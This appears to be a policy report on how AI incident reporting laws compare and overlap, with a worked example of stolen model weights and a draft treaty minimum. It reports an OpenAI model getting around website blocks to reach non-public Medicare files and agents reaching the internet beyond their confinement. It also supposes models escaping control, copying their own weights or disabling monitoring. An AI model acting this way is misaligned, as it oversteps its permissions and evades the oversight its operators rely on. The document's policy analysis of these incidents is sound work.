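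### AI incidents and the entry point

The AI Act is not among the laws the entry point would serve. One likely reason is that the Commission put its changes to the AI Act in a separate proposal, which the Council adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Another likely reason is that the other laws mostly deal with disrupted services and security breaches, which cybersecurity agencies know how to handle. For example, a recruitment program that discriminates against women is a serious incident under the AI Act, but a cybersecurity team could do little about it.

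Adding the AI Act to the EU portal would be fairly cheap, since connecting each further law would cost €500,000, according to the Commission's slides. But the AI Act would need a provision directing firms to the portal. Under the Council's June draft, which replaces the EU portal with national ones, future amendments to other laws are expected to set the date from which firms use the national portals.

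DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an association of technology companies, wants the entry point to cover the AI Act from the start. It also asks for three changes that a portal alone would not bring:

- one mandatory reporting template, in line with international standards
- a common deadline of 72 hours for the first substantive report
- a common starting point for that deadline, when the firm has confirmed the incident

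The association argues that the current deadlines make companies file premature updates when they should be fixing the problem. The first two requests are reasonable, at least for cyberattacks. The third is riskier, because a firm that investigated slowly would get a later deadline. Current European guidance on data breaches and cyberattacks calls for a prompt investigation, which gives firms less room to delay.

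Including the AI Act in a shared portal would help most when one company has to file under several laws. If a thief stole an unreleased model and some user data from a developer that also counts as a cloud provider, the developer could owe reports under NIS2 and the GDPR, in addition to one it had promised under the Code of Practice. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the developer were different companies and had different things to report, so a portal would have saved them little work. It might have helped officials match the two accounts, but only if the AI Office and the cybersecurity authorities could see enough of each other's reports to notice the connection.

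### Objections about security and national control

In March, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the EU portal in a joint paper, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (Council of the EU, 2026), mainly over security. Reports describe how attackers got in and which weaknesses remain, so a portal that collected them from 27 countries would be an attractive target. If it broke down, firms in all those countries would lose their usual way of reporting.

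The six governments also argued that a report is often a request for help. A small company under attack may already know and trust its national response team, and an EU portal could interfere with that relationship. They added that most firms operate in only one or a few countries, so the portal would complicate filing for many to help a minority. They wanted reporting to remain solely a national responsibility.

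The Commission had answered some of these concerns three weeks earlier. According to its slides, the portal need not store reports centrally, could connect to existing national platforms, and would leave firms free to talk to their national authorities directly. This addresses the worry about trust fairly well but does less for security, because a portal that stores nothing still carries every report, and an intruder might be able to read or block them on the way.

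The argument about firms that operate in one country is weak for frontier AI, since the largest developers offer their models across the EU. But those developers need the portal less for their AI Act reports, because Article 55 already requires them to send these to one central body, the AI Office.

The governments largely won. Pisonero Hernández reported in June, in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, that more than a dozen member states supported a compromise from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council. Each country would set up a national entry point, and ENISA would run only an information point, a website that helps firms work out which duties apply and directs them to the right national portal. Under the June draft, this website could not receive or store reports.

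Estonia suggested a common open-source system, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026) explains that ENISA would develop one for any country that wanted it. This would save small countries money. The Commission estimated that setting up a national platform covering just two or three laws could cost from €150,000 to €1.5 million, and more for complex systems.

CENTR, which represents Europe's national internet domain registries, opposes an EU portal but complained that governments were also weakening the plan for national ones. The drafts support this complaint. One version required a national entry point to perform at least one task from a list that included receiving notifications and passing information to other authorities. The next said only that it "may" perform relevant tasks. The preamble still describes a single notification that reaches every competent authority, but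 a country could arguably comply with the article and still make the hospital file twice.

The Council was due to agree its position at the end of June. It took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to the Czech industry association AAVIT. The position it agreed in October keeps the national entry points and the information point. White notes that it also contains provisions "towards a harmonised framework for incident notification" and on cross-border notifications.

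Those provisions may matter more than the portals because a shared form has broader support. The six governments that rejected the EU portal still wanted more closely aligned deadlines and templates, common definitions, and an agreed set of data for firms to report.

The European Parliament must still agree its position before any of this can become law. Two of its committees published a joint draft report in June that included cybersecurity measures, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council's June draft would give countries 30 months to put the entry points into use. If the law entered into force in July 2027, the hospital might have to wait until January 2030 to use one.

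### FIRE: a shared form for financial firms

Banks operating in several countries have had to file duplicate reports for years. Under DORA, a bank in Frankfurt must send its first notice of an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. American banking regulators allow 36 hours after the bank determines that a notifiable incident has occurred. A bank with offices in both places may have to report one payment system failure to several regulators and answer different questions from each.

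The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries and a few others, published a common form in April 2025. Its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) covers operational incidents, including cyberattacks. It has about a hundred data fields in four groups:

- who is reporting, and to whom
- what happened
- what effects the incident had
- how the firm resolved it, and what it learned

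Roughly half of the form's fields are optional, so an authority can adopt a short version or a long one. A bank fills in more of the form at each stage, from the initial report to the intermediate and final ones. The FSB also published a machine-readable version, which lets a bank's software prepare the report and a regulator's software sort it. Each field has a fixed definition, so two regulators that receive the same entry should understand it the same way.

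FIRE does not set a trigger or a deadline for reporting. The FSB left these to national authorities, whose legal powers and purposes differ, and this probably made agreement easier. But the bank would still have to notify Frankfurt earlier than its American regulator, and an outage could be reportable to one and not the other. FIRE can make reports easier to prepare, but it does not add any that the law does not already require.

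Adoption of FIRE is voluntary, because the FSB cannot make binding rules. British regulators took the draft format into account when they proposed new rules on operational incidents in December 2024. The EU already had its own compulsory templates under DORA, which has applied since January 2025. An authority with a working form has little reason to replace it to help banks that also report elsewhere. It could instead map its own fields onto FIRE's so that software could translate between them.

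Because some fields are optional, the bank still has to complete two versions of the form if one regulator asks for the cause of an incident and another does not. A report that satisfied the second regulator would also be of limited use to the first.

### CIRCIA and overlapping American rules

The United States has considered all four kinds of alignment for cyberattack reporting. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) created a general duty for important organisations to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It also set up a council of federal agencies to coordinate the many existing reporting duties.

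In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security published the council's findings. The council counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. The deadlines vary widely. Banks have 36 hours, for example, whereas a hospital has up to 60 days to tell the health department about a breach of health information affecting 500 or more people.

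The council proposed a model definition that agencies could adopt as a shared trigger. It covers an incident that leads to any of these effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in an organisation's systems
- a disruption of its business or services
- unauthorised access to the personal information of a significant number of people
- a potential disruption of other critical infrastructure

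An incident the organisation is still investigating also counts if it could reasonably lead to one of them. This is a sensible answer to Arnold and Llerena's objection to triggers that depend on an investigation. The model deadline is 72 hours from when the organisation reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred.

The council also drew up a model form and recommended that the government study a single portal. But it could not compel agencies to adopt any of this. Some agencies have their own statutes, which only Congress can change, and agencies collect reports for different reasons. A securities regulator wants to know whether investors need a warning, while CISA wants to know whether the same attacker is inside other networks. Both can use a single definition of a reportable incident only if they accept some reports they would not otherwise have asked for.

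CIRCIA's most useful idea for AI is its exception for substantially similar reports. An organisation does not have to report to CISA if another federal law already requires it to send substantially similar information to another agency within a substantially similar time. The other agency must also have an agreement with CISA and a way of passing the report on. Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, the report would have to reach CISA by the organisation's own deadline for reporting to it.

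Suppose a power company has to report to CISA by noon on Thursday and sends a similar report to its energy regulator on Wednesday. If the regulator forwards it by noon on Thursday, the company doesn't have to report to CISA separately. If the regulator normally takes two days to forward reports, the company could not use the exception, because CISA would receive the information too late.

CIRCIA's exception is a much safer form of substituted compliance than the one in SB 53, under which California could accept a federal standard and then stop receiving reports. CIRCIA applies the exception only if the other agency shares its reports with CISA, so firms file fewer reports and CISA still gets the information. But for each pair of agencies, officials must compare the two sets of questions and negotiate an agreement. CISA would have to do this many times to make a large difference to 45 requirements.

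CIRCIA's duty to report begins only when a final rule takes effect. Congress set an October 2025 deadline for that rule, but CISA missed it and moved its target to May 2026. The proposed rule would have covered about 316,000 organisations, which many companies objected was too many.

Like NIS2, CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the organisation whose systems suffer the incident, and it covers only organisations in critical infrastructure sectors. Even perfectly harmonised American cyber rules would therefore give the government the victim's account of such an attack but not the AI developer's.

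### The OECD's common framework for AI incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria include the date and place of the incident, the kind and severity of the harm, the people affected, the industry, and the AI model and its task. The OECD drew on its own system for classifying AI, its portal for product recalls, and databases that collect AI incidents from news reports.

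Only seven of the framework's 29 criteria are mandatory. A short list is practical for a journalist or a member of the public, who may know that a chatbot gave dangerous advice but not which model it used. It is less suitable for a frontier developer, which knows far more and may prefer not to disclose the rest voluntarily. Two governments could both adopt the framework and still receive reports with the 22 optional criteria filled in differently or left blank.

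The OECD's work comes closer to a shared trigger than FIRE does, because it includes definitions. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several harms. These harms closely resemble those listed in Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act.

The OECD's definition, however, does not require a disruption of critical infrastructure to be serious and irreversible, so a two-day blackout would count even if the grid then recovered. The OECD also has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. This includes many near misses, whereas Wei and Heim use "hazard" only for a dangerous condition. An official comparing reports from two countries would need to know which meaning of "hazard" each one used.

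The definitions also do little to cover the events that worry governments most in frontier AI. If a model is stolen but nobody has used it yet, the theft has not clearly caused any of the listed harms, so it would count as a hazard at most. A country that required reports only for what the OECD defines as incidents, and not for hazards, would hear about the theft no sooner than California would.

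Governments have made only modest use of the OECD's framework. The European Commission said it wanted its draft guidance on serious incidents to align with the framework, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires firms to use it. The framework is voluntary, and no authority receives reports under it by a set deadline. A developer could complete all 29 criteria for an escaped agent and still have no legal duty to send the report to anyone.

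## Where the laws agree, conflict and leave gaps

A shared form or portal saves firms work only when several laws require a report of the same event. The GDPR, NIS2, the two parts of the EU AI Act and SB 53 overlap less than their similar wording suggests. None covers all the events that another covers, so a firm cannot satisfy them all by complying with only the strictest.

### The five duties side by side

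In the column on general-purpose models, "Code" marks what comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. The rest comes from the AI Act itself.

| | GDPR | NIS2 | AI Act: high-risk systems | AI Act: general-purpose models | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Controller of the data | Firms in 18 listed sectors | Provider | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer |
| Trigger | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Compromise of data or services that causes or could cause severe disruption, loss or damage | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights | The same harms. Code: also serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury through model theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that shows a higher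 catastrophic risk |
| Awareness | Reasonable certainty | Reasonable certainty (digital providers) | Undefined, but the provider must see at least a likely causal link | Code: the firm knows its model was involved | "Discovering" the incident, undefined |
| First deadline | 72 hours | 24 hours | 2, 10 or 15 days | No undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people |
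| Final report | None, but missing facts must follow | One month after the 72-hour notification | No deadline | Code: 60 days after resolution | None |
| Recipient | National data protection authority | National CSIRT or supervisory authority | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office in some cases | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Cal OES, or a suitable public safety authority if the danger is imminent |
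| Onward notification | Lead authority works with those of other affected member states | Affected member states and ENISA, where appropriate | Commission, immediately | None specified in Article 55 | Optional, and only within the United States |

Under all five duties, deadlines run from the firm's knowledge of an incident, not from the incident itself, and a firm can add facts after its first report. Firms report only to authorities in the EU or California, and those authorities do not have to warn countries outside the EU or the United States, respectively.

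A firm can comply with most of the differing rules at once, since a report filed on the first day also meets a 15-day deadline. The closest thing to a conflict concerns repairs. A firm under attack wants to patch its software immediately, but the provider of a high-risk AI system must notify the authority before making any change that could hide the cause of the incident. The provider can meet both needs by notifying the authority first, though it may overlook this step during an attack.

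The thresholds are harder to reconcile because neither California's nor the EU's is consistently lower. If a developer loses control of an agent and the agent causes a minor injury, such as a sprained wrist, the developer must report it to California, but the AI Act covers only serious harm to health. If someone steals a model and nobody is hurt, the Code requires a report but California does not. To accept one report in place of another, an official would have to compare the laws event by event.

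### One attack, hour by hour

Suppose a developer in San Francisco suffers an attack on Monday 7 December 2026. An intruder copies the weights of one of its models along with 40,000 user records, then knocks out its cloud service for 50 minutes. The attack injures nobody. Which reports the developer owes depends on several assumptions:

- Its main EU establishment, where it makes its decisions about data and security, is in Brussels.
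- It sells access to its models over the internet and counts as a cloud provider under NIS2.
- It has signed the Code of Practice. The stolen model is on sale in the EU and took more than 10^26 calculations to train.
- The records contain the names, email addresses and chat histories of its own users, all of whom live in the EU. American users would bring in state data breach laws.
- The attack affects no high-risk AI system and no product under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the company is not listed on a stock exchange.

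All times are in Brussels, nine hours ahead of San Francisco.

| Time | Event | Effect on deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 03:00 | The intruder copies the weights and the user records | None, because nobody at the firm knows |
| Monday 08:00 | The intruder shuts down the whole cloud service | None yet |
| Monday 08:30 | The outage passes 30 minutes | The NIS2 deadlines start |
| Monday 08:50 | Engineers restore the service | None |
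| Monday 14:00 | Engineers confirm that somebody copied the user records | The GDPR's 72 hours start |
| Tuesday 10:00 | A contractor confirms the theft of the weights | The Code's five days start |

The outage is the least important of the three losses, but it starts the first deadline, at half past eleven on Sunday night in San Francisco. The developer then owes these reports:

| Report | Recipient | Due |
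|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | Tuesday 8 December, 08:30 |
| NIS2 incident notification | Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | Thursday 10 December, 08:30 |
| GDPR notification | Belgian data protection authority | Thursday 10 December, 14:00 |
| GDPR notice to victims, if the risk to them is high | The 40,000 users | Without undue delay |
| First report under the Code | AI Office | Sunday 13 December |
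| NIS2 final report | Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | 10 January 2027 |
| First update under the Code | AI Office | 10 January 2027 |
| Final report under the Code | AI Office | 60 days after resolution |
| SB 53 report | Cal OES | Not required |

That makes at least seven filings with three authorities, and none in the state where the developer has its headquarters. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force on the day of the attack, and would not require a report of it even if they were.

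The early warning is due before anyone has confirmed that the weights were stolen, so it would probably cover only the outage and a suspected crime. The first report that has to cover the weights is Thursday's NIS2 notification, more than three days after the theft.

It is unclear when a theft of model weights counts as resolved. The firm can fix the security flaw quickly, but it cannot get the stolen copy back. On a strict reading of the Code, it would have to send the AI Office an update every four weeks for as long as the thief has the model.

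### Whether the firm must report the stolen weights alone

If the intruder copied only the weights, without causing an outage or taking user records, the GDPR would not apply unless somebody could extract personal data from the model. NIS2 would still apply because the weights are a trade secret, but the early warning would instead be due at 10:00 on Wednesday, 24 hours after the contractor's confirmation. The report to the AI Office would still be due by Sunday.

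The AI Act itself probably requires no notification. No AI system malfunctioned, and a theft that hurts nobody causes none of the harms in Article 3(49). A lawyer might argue that the theft seriously harmed the developer's property, but it would probably fail the draft guidance's test for property damage because the developer can still run its model.

The theft is therefore reportable in the EU. If the company did not sell cloud services, however, NIS2 would probably not apply. If it had also not signed the Code, it would not have to report the theft, even though the stolen model would be just as dangerous.

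California would not receive a report in any of these versions, because nobody is hurt and the theft of the weights would not qualify as a catastrophic loss of property. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, shows that "property" includes intangible property, and the weights of a leading model could well be worth more than $1 billion, the threshold for a catastrophic loss. However, the loss must arise from an incident in which the model itself does something dangerous, such as evading its developer's control, and here a human intruder copied the weights.

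The argument would be stronger if the model had copied its own weights to a server outside the company. The developer could still reply that it hasn't lost any property, because it still has the original weights.

In SB 53's findings, the Legislature called timely reporting essential so that authorities learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A frontier model held by an unknown thief seems to be such a risk.

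### The same attack with an injury

Adding an injury does not settle the matter in California, because it depends on what caused the injury.

Suppose first that a hospital in Ghent uses the developer's cloud service to monitor patients. During the outage, hospital staff miss an alert and a patient suffers lasting harm. The European deadlines barely change. The developer adds the injury to its NIS2 notification. The Code allows 15 days to report serious harm to health, but the five-day report on the theft is due sooner.

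Under SB 53, the injury must result from unauthorised access to the weights, or from their alteration or removal. Most naturally read, this means the developer still has nothing to report, because the patient was hurt by the outage rather than by the copying of the weights. An attorney general could argue that the intruder copied the weights and caused the outage in a single break-in. If the hospital tells the developer about the patient on 9 December, a cautious developer would report to Cal OES by 24 December.

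In another version, the outage hurts nobody, but on 20 January 2027 the thief uses the stolen model to take over the machinery in a Sacramento warehouse, and a worker's hand is broken. The police connect the attack to the stolen model and tell the developer on 25 January. The theft has now clearly resulted in an injury, so several reports are due:

- by 26 January, to the police or another suitable authority, if the developer finds that the thief could soon hurt somebody else
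- by 28 January, to New York and Illinois, if their new laws cover a theft from before they took effect and New York's covers this model
- by 7 February, in the next update to the AI Office
- by 9 February, to Cal OES

Cal OES could therefore receive its first report 63 days after the developer confirmed the theft. The worker's employer might have been able to take precautions in that time if anyone had warned it. If the police never identified the model, the developer would not know that it owed California a report.

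### What the reports would contain

The table below lists what each set of rules expressly requires across the whole series of reports. Official forms can cover more, as the EDPB's template for data breaches does by including the countries affected. The table omits Article 73 of the AI Act because that article contains no comparable list.

| Field | GDPR | NIS2 | Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
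| What happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consequences or harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| What the firm has done about it | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Date of the incident | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Root cause | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Who suffered harm or is at risk | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Kinds and number of records | Yes | – | – | – |
| Contact person | Yes | – | – | – |
| Whether the firm suspects a malicious act | – | Yes | – | – |
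| Effects in other countries | – | Yes | – | – |
| Technical traces of the attacker | – | Yes | – | – |
| Which model was involved, with evidence | – | – | Yes | – |
| Safeguards that failed | – | – | Yes | – |
| Related patterns in monitoring data | – | – | Yes | – |
| Recommendations to the authorities | – | – | Yes | – |
| Whether the incident involved internal use | – | – | – | Yes |
| Why the event is reportable | – | – | – | Yes |

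A description of what happened is the only field common to all four lists. Eleven of the 17 fields appear in only one list. Two lists omit the date of the incident, although no firm is likely to leave it out. A developer could still record all 17 fields in one file and draw each report from it, because none of the requirements contradict each other.

Neither the GDPR nor NIS2 requires a firm to identify the model, disclose whether the incident involved internal use, or describe the AI safeguards that failed. In the hypothetical attack, the Belgian cybersecurity centre would learn that the developer had lost a trade secret, but might not learn that the secret was a model that finds software flaws or whether the stolen copy still had its safety filters.

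The AI Office would know much more about the model. But the Code does not require the firm to report the traces that other firms could use to look for the same thief, or to list the countries affected. A foreign government that wanted to protect itself would need both reports to recognise the thief and to know what the thief can now do.

California's four fields don't include the name of the model, though the "short and plain statement" would presumably supply it.

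### Six kinds of gap

A government can fail to hear of a serious incident because the law does not cover it, the firm that must report knows too little, or an official does not pass the report on. Small changes to the hypothetical attack produce six kinds of gap.

| Gap | Change to the attack | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | The thief takes the weights and hurts nobody | SB 53 does not apply, and the AI Act probably doesn't either |
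| Near miss | An alarm stops the intruder at the login page | No law requires a report |
| Internal use | The developer has never released the stolen model, and the theft later leads to a death | The developer can argue that Article 55 does not apply |
| Developer against victim | The thief uses the model to shut down a port in Rotterdam | The port reports under NIS2 but cannot identify the model |
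| Delayed discovery | Nobody checks the logs until March | Every deadline starts three months late |
| Report stops at the first authority | The thief is in Japan, where the developer has no customers | No official has to warn Japan |

The harm threshold is the largest gap in California's SB 53. The dispute over internal use arises only under the AI Act, because neither NIS2 nor SB 53 distinguishes between secret and public models. California and the EU could each fix their own law by adopting provisions from the other's.

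No regime requires firms to report every near miss, not even NIS2 and the Code, which mention them. A longer list of reportable harms would not close this gap, because a near miss by definition causes none of them.

The gap between developer and victim is harder to notice, because an authority receives a report and may believe it covers the whole incident. Delayed discovery weakens all five duties, and a shorter deadline would not fix it, as the Hugging Face case showed.

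Even when a firm reports an incident as required, the first authority to receive the report may not pass it on. If California lowered its harm threshold, Cal OES would be told of the stolen weights within 15 days but could still decide not to share the report with other authorities.

### China's two sets of rules

China's cybersecurity reporting rules took effect on 1 November 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), they bind Chinese and foreign network operators in China and cover only fairly large incidents, such as a breach involving the personal information of more than a million people. That is 25 times as many people as in the invented attack. Whether the outage or the stolen weights would count depends on separate classification guidelines.

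China's deadlines are far shorter than European ones. Under the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* (English translation by the China Law Library), a firm has one hour to report an incident that affects critical information infrastructure. Central government bodies and their affiliates have two hours, and other operators have four. The rules do not specify when the time starts, but Latham & Watkins infers from earlier official guidance that it starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident (*China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*).

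China's rules also set deadlines for officials. If an ordinary firm becomes aware of a reportable incident at noon, its report must reach the provincial cyberspace agency by 4 p.m. and the national agency by 5 p.m. Agencies that break the rules can face sanctions. These deadlines and sanctions close the last of the six gaps within China much more firmly than NIS2 does within the EU, but the rules contain nothing about notifying other countries.

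The report's contents resemble those of a NIS2 report, plus how the incident may develop and any ransom demand. If a firm cannot establish some facts in time, it may send them within 24 hours. It must submit a full analysis, including who was liable, within 30 days of resolving the incident. The rules provide for harsher penalties when late or misleading reports lead to serious harm, and for leniency towards those who respond and report properly. Requiring firms to name the people responsible may help the authorities punish them, but may also make reports less candid.

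An incident counts only if it harms networks, information systems or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or the economy, which excludes near misses. None of the required fields concerns an AI model.

China's 2023 rule on generative AI binds AI developers and requires providers to report illegal content. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Article 14 also requires providers to remove the content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report any misuse by users. The institute points out that the rule is not directly tied to catastrophic risks.

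If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a company in Brazil, the developer might have nothing to report under either set of rules, because the break-in might not harm any network in China or produce any unlawful content. Brazil would be in the same position if the agent had come from California.

Companies may have channels to government that the law does not require. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had contact points at government agencies and a 24-hour communication protocol for particular risks, such as biological and cyber ones. Its answer is weak evidence of how these channels would work in a crisis.

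### Australia's proposal on "rogue" AI

Australia has proposed reporting rules written for AI agents. In September 2026, the newsletter writer cmwlsn described planned national rules that could require AI companies to report "rogue AI" incidents (*AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, 2026). That month, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) was consulting on requirements for large data centres and AI training in Australia (*Getting it right*, 2026). A condition for training models in Australia might not bind a firm whose agents run elsewhere.

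The government had just learned of an incident of that kind. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around website blocks and reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The files held aggregated data, and the prime minister said the model had obtained no personal details. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the incident in August but didn't tell the government until mid-September, in an email to a public inbox.

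Roughly half or more of the three months between the incident and the email passed before OpenAI knew of the incident. It then took two to six weeks to write the email. If it learned of the incident at the very end of August, it might have met a 15-day deadline like California's. It would have missed the Code's five-day deadline in any case, although the Code covers reports to the AI Office, not to the Australian government.

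In November the Australian government announced six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there, including one to report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties on firms that do not "rapidly" notify the government, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not published a deadline in hours or days, and it does not plan to introduce a bill before 2027.

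A separate official review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". That trigger requires neither an injury nor a billion dollars of damage, so it would cover the Medicare case and very probably the Hugging Face breach. But "misaligned behaviour" is vague and could arguably include a chatbot flattering its users, which few officials would want reported every time.

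The review also recommended exploring ways to encourage reports of near misses, for example by protecting developers who disclose them. These protections could resemble Australia's existing limits on how the government may use what firms tell it about cyberattacks. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but this one commits it only to exploring options.

The Australian proposals could therefore narrow the gaps on harm thresholds and near misses. They also put the duty to notify on the developer, which is most likely to know which model was involved. They would do less about delayed discovery, although a planned duty to maintain security controls throughout development might lead firms to notice incidents sooner.

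The Medicare case also shows that one government can be slow to act on a report it has received. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticises both the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure and the government's handling of it. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but were unsure how new this incident was, so departments did not consider its wider implications early on. The review recommends that technical agencies share more information with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who could then quickly bring in other departments.

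## A common minimum for a treaty

A common minimum would be the set of triggers, deadlines and report contents that every party to a treaty must put into its own law. Parties could set stricter rules. For many countries, this would be the first complete duty to notify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most provisions on serious AI incidents name a body to report to but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. Australia had 45 provisions on general-purpose AI and the United Kingdom 44, but each had only two on serious incidents.

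### What researchers and governments have proposed

Wei and Heim set out seven choices that anyone designing an incident reporting system must make. The table pairs each choice with some of their evidence from other American industries.

| Dimension | Options | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Systems that pursue both are rare, so a government may need two |
| Who submits and receives reports | Firms, staff, users, victims, third parties, governments | The US National Response Center takes reports of spills and rail accidents, then routes them to the right agency |
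| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most systems do not take both safety and rights incidents |
| Level of risk | Hazards, situations (hazards exposed to the outside world), near misses or harm events | In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Manufacturers acting under a legal duty file about 90% of the reports in the main US database on drugs and medical devices |
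| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Mandatory systems for companies are mostly open or confidential |
| Actions after a report | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | An international system for nuclear incidents generally admits only countries that already have a national one |

Treaty drafters can learn from loopholes in earlier reporting rules. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. When American car makers faced unclear rules on which safety documents to hand over, they denied that defects existed, and one later recalled vehicles for the fault it had denied.

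The evidence comes from the United States and mostly concerns safety rather than security, so it offers little guidance on stolen models. The nuclear admission rule still looks worth copying, because a state that joined an AI treaty before requiring its firms to notify it of serious incidents would have no reports to pass on.

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026, aimed at US states and the EU:

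- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it
- specify which data developers must preserve
- pilot safe harbours, which protect firms that report early and candidly
- require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry

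Many states lack the expert staff and access to firms' systems needed for investigations and follow-up. A treaty could leave these two tasks to national law at first, and authorities would still receive the warnings it requires.

The most detailed proposal for the international step is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026). It uses eight criteria to sort incidents into those that call for an international response, those that call only for an alert, and those that need neither. Gomez, Ball and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented cases, of which five called for a response, two for an alert and three for no action.

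They also found that rules that apply only after harm is confirmed take effect too late when a model is stolen or there is a credible weapons threat. A developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next. They therefore want some events to trigger an international response immediately, before anyone is hurt.

In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a looser arrangement: a voluntary pilot in which countries would exchange reports of AI failures and near misses, including reports from businesses and public bodies that use AI. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), participants would start by agreeing on incident categories and the details to record. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting where Wong spoke, announced expert talks on AI safety but gave no timetable and did not say the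 pilot would go ahead.

Earlier that month, at a closed meeting in Singapore, several countries had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report AI-driven cyberattacks faster, according to *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also includes preparing for severe cross-border incidents in the company's plan for international cooperation.

### The draft in outline

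The draft below combines these proposals with existing laws. "Inference" marks a choice that goes beyond them.

| Element | Draft minimum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train | SB 53; the EU AI Act covers these models too |
| Stage of a model's life | From the start of the main training run, including tests and internal use | GovAI; the EU's Code of Practice |
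| Triggers | Five listed events, plus near misses in which a safeguard failed | GovAI; Gomez and colleagues; exact wording is inference |
| Awareness | Reasonable belief, or 72 hours after the first sign if the firm cannot rule the event out | New York and Illinois laws; the 72-hour limit is inference |
| First notice | 24 hours if the danger continues, otherwise 72 hours | NIS2; New York and Illinois laws |
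| Update | 15 days after awareness, then every four weeks | Code of Practice; the 15 days are inference |
| Final report | 60 days after the firm has contained the incident | Code of Practice; "contained" is inference |
| Near misses | One batch a month | Inference |
| Recipient | One office in each state, on call at all hours | Nuclear and health treaties |
| Onward notification | 24 hours after the office receives the first notice, above a higher threshold | Gomez and colleagues for the threshold; the deadline is inference |

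### Triggers and coverage

A closed list tells a firm what to look for and gives it less room to argue. The draft has five triggers:

- **Theft or tampering.** Somebody copies, takes or alters a frontier model's weights without permission.
- **Loss of control.** Without an instruction to do so, a model acts outside the environment to which its developer or operator confined it, or disables the monitoring meant to watch it.
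- **Intrusion.** A model, acting largely on its own, enters another organisation's systems or private files without permission, whether or not a person gave it the task.
- **Weapons help.** A model gives a user expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Serious harm.** A model plays a material part in a death, a serious injury or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

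Only the last trigger requires harm. It uses the EU AI Act's test without the word "irreversible", so a two-day blackout would count. The triggers for theft, loss of control and weapons help are based on the events that Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately. These three and the intrusion trigger leave out the actor's intent because officials can seldom establish it in the first hours. Health officials likewise report outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate.

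Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour when they test models, so the list needs an exception. An event should not count if a test was designed to produce it and its effects stayed inside the test. The exception would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they reached the internet in late May, so OpenAI would have had to report the event then.

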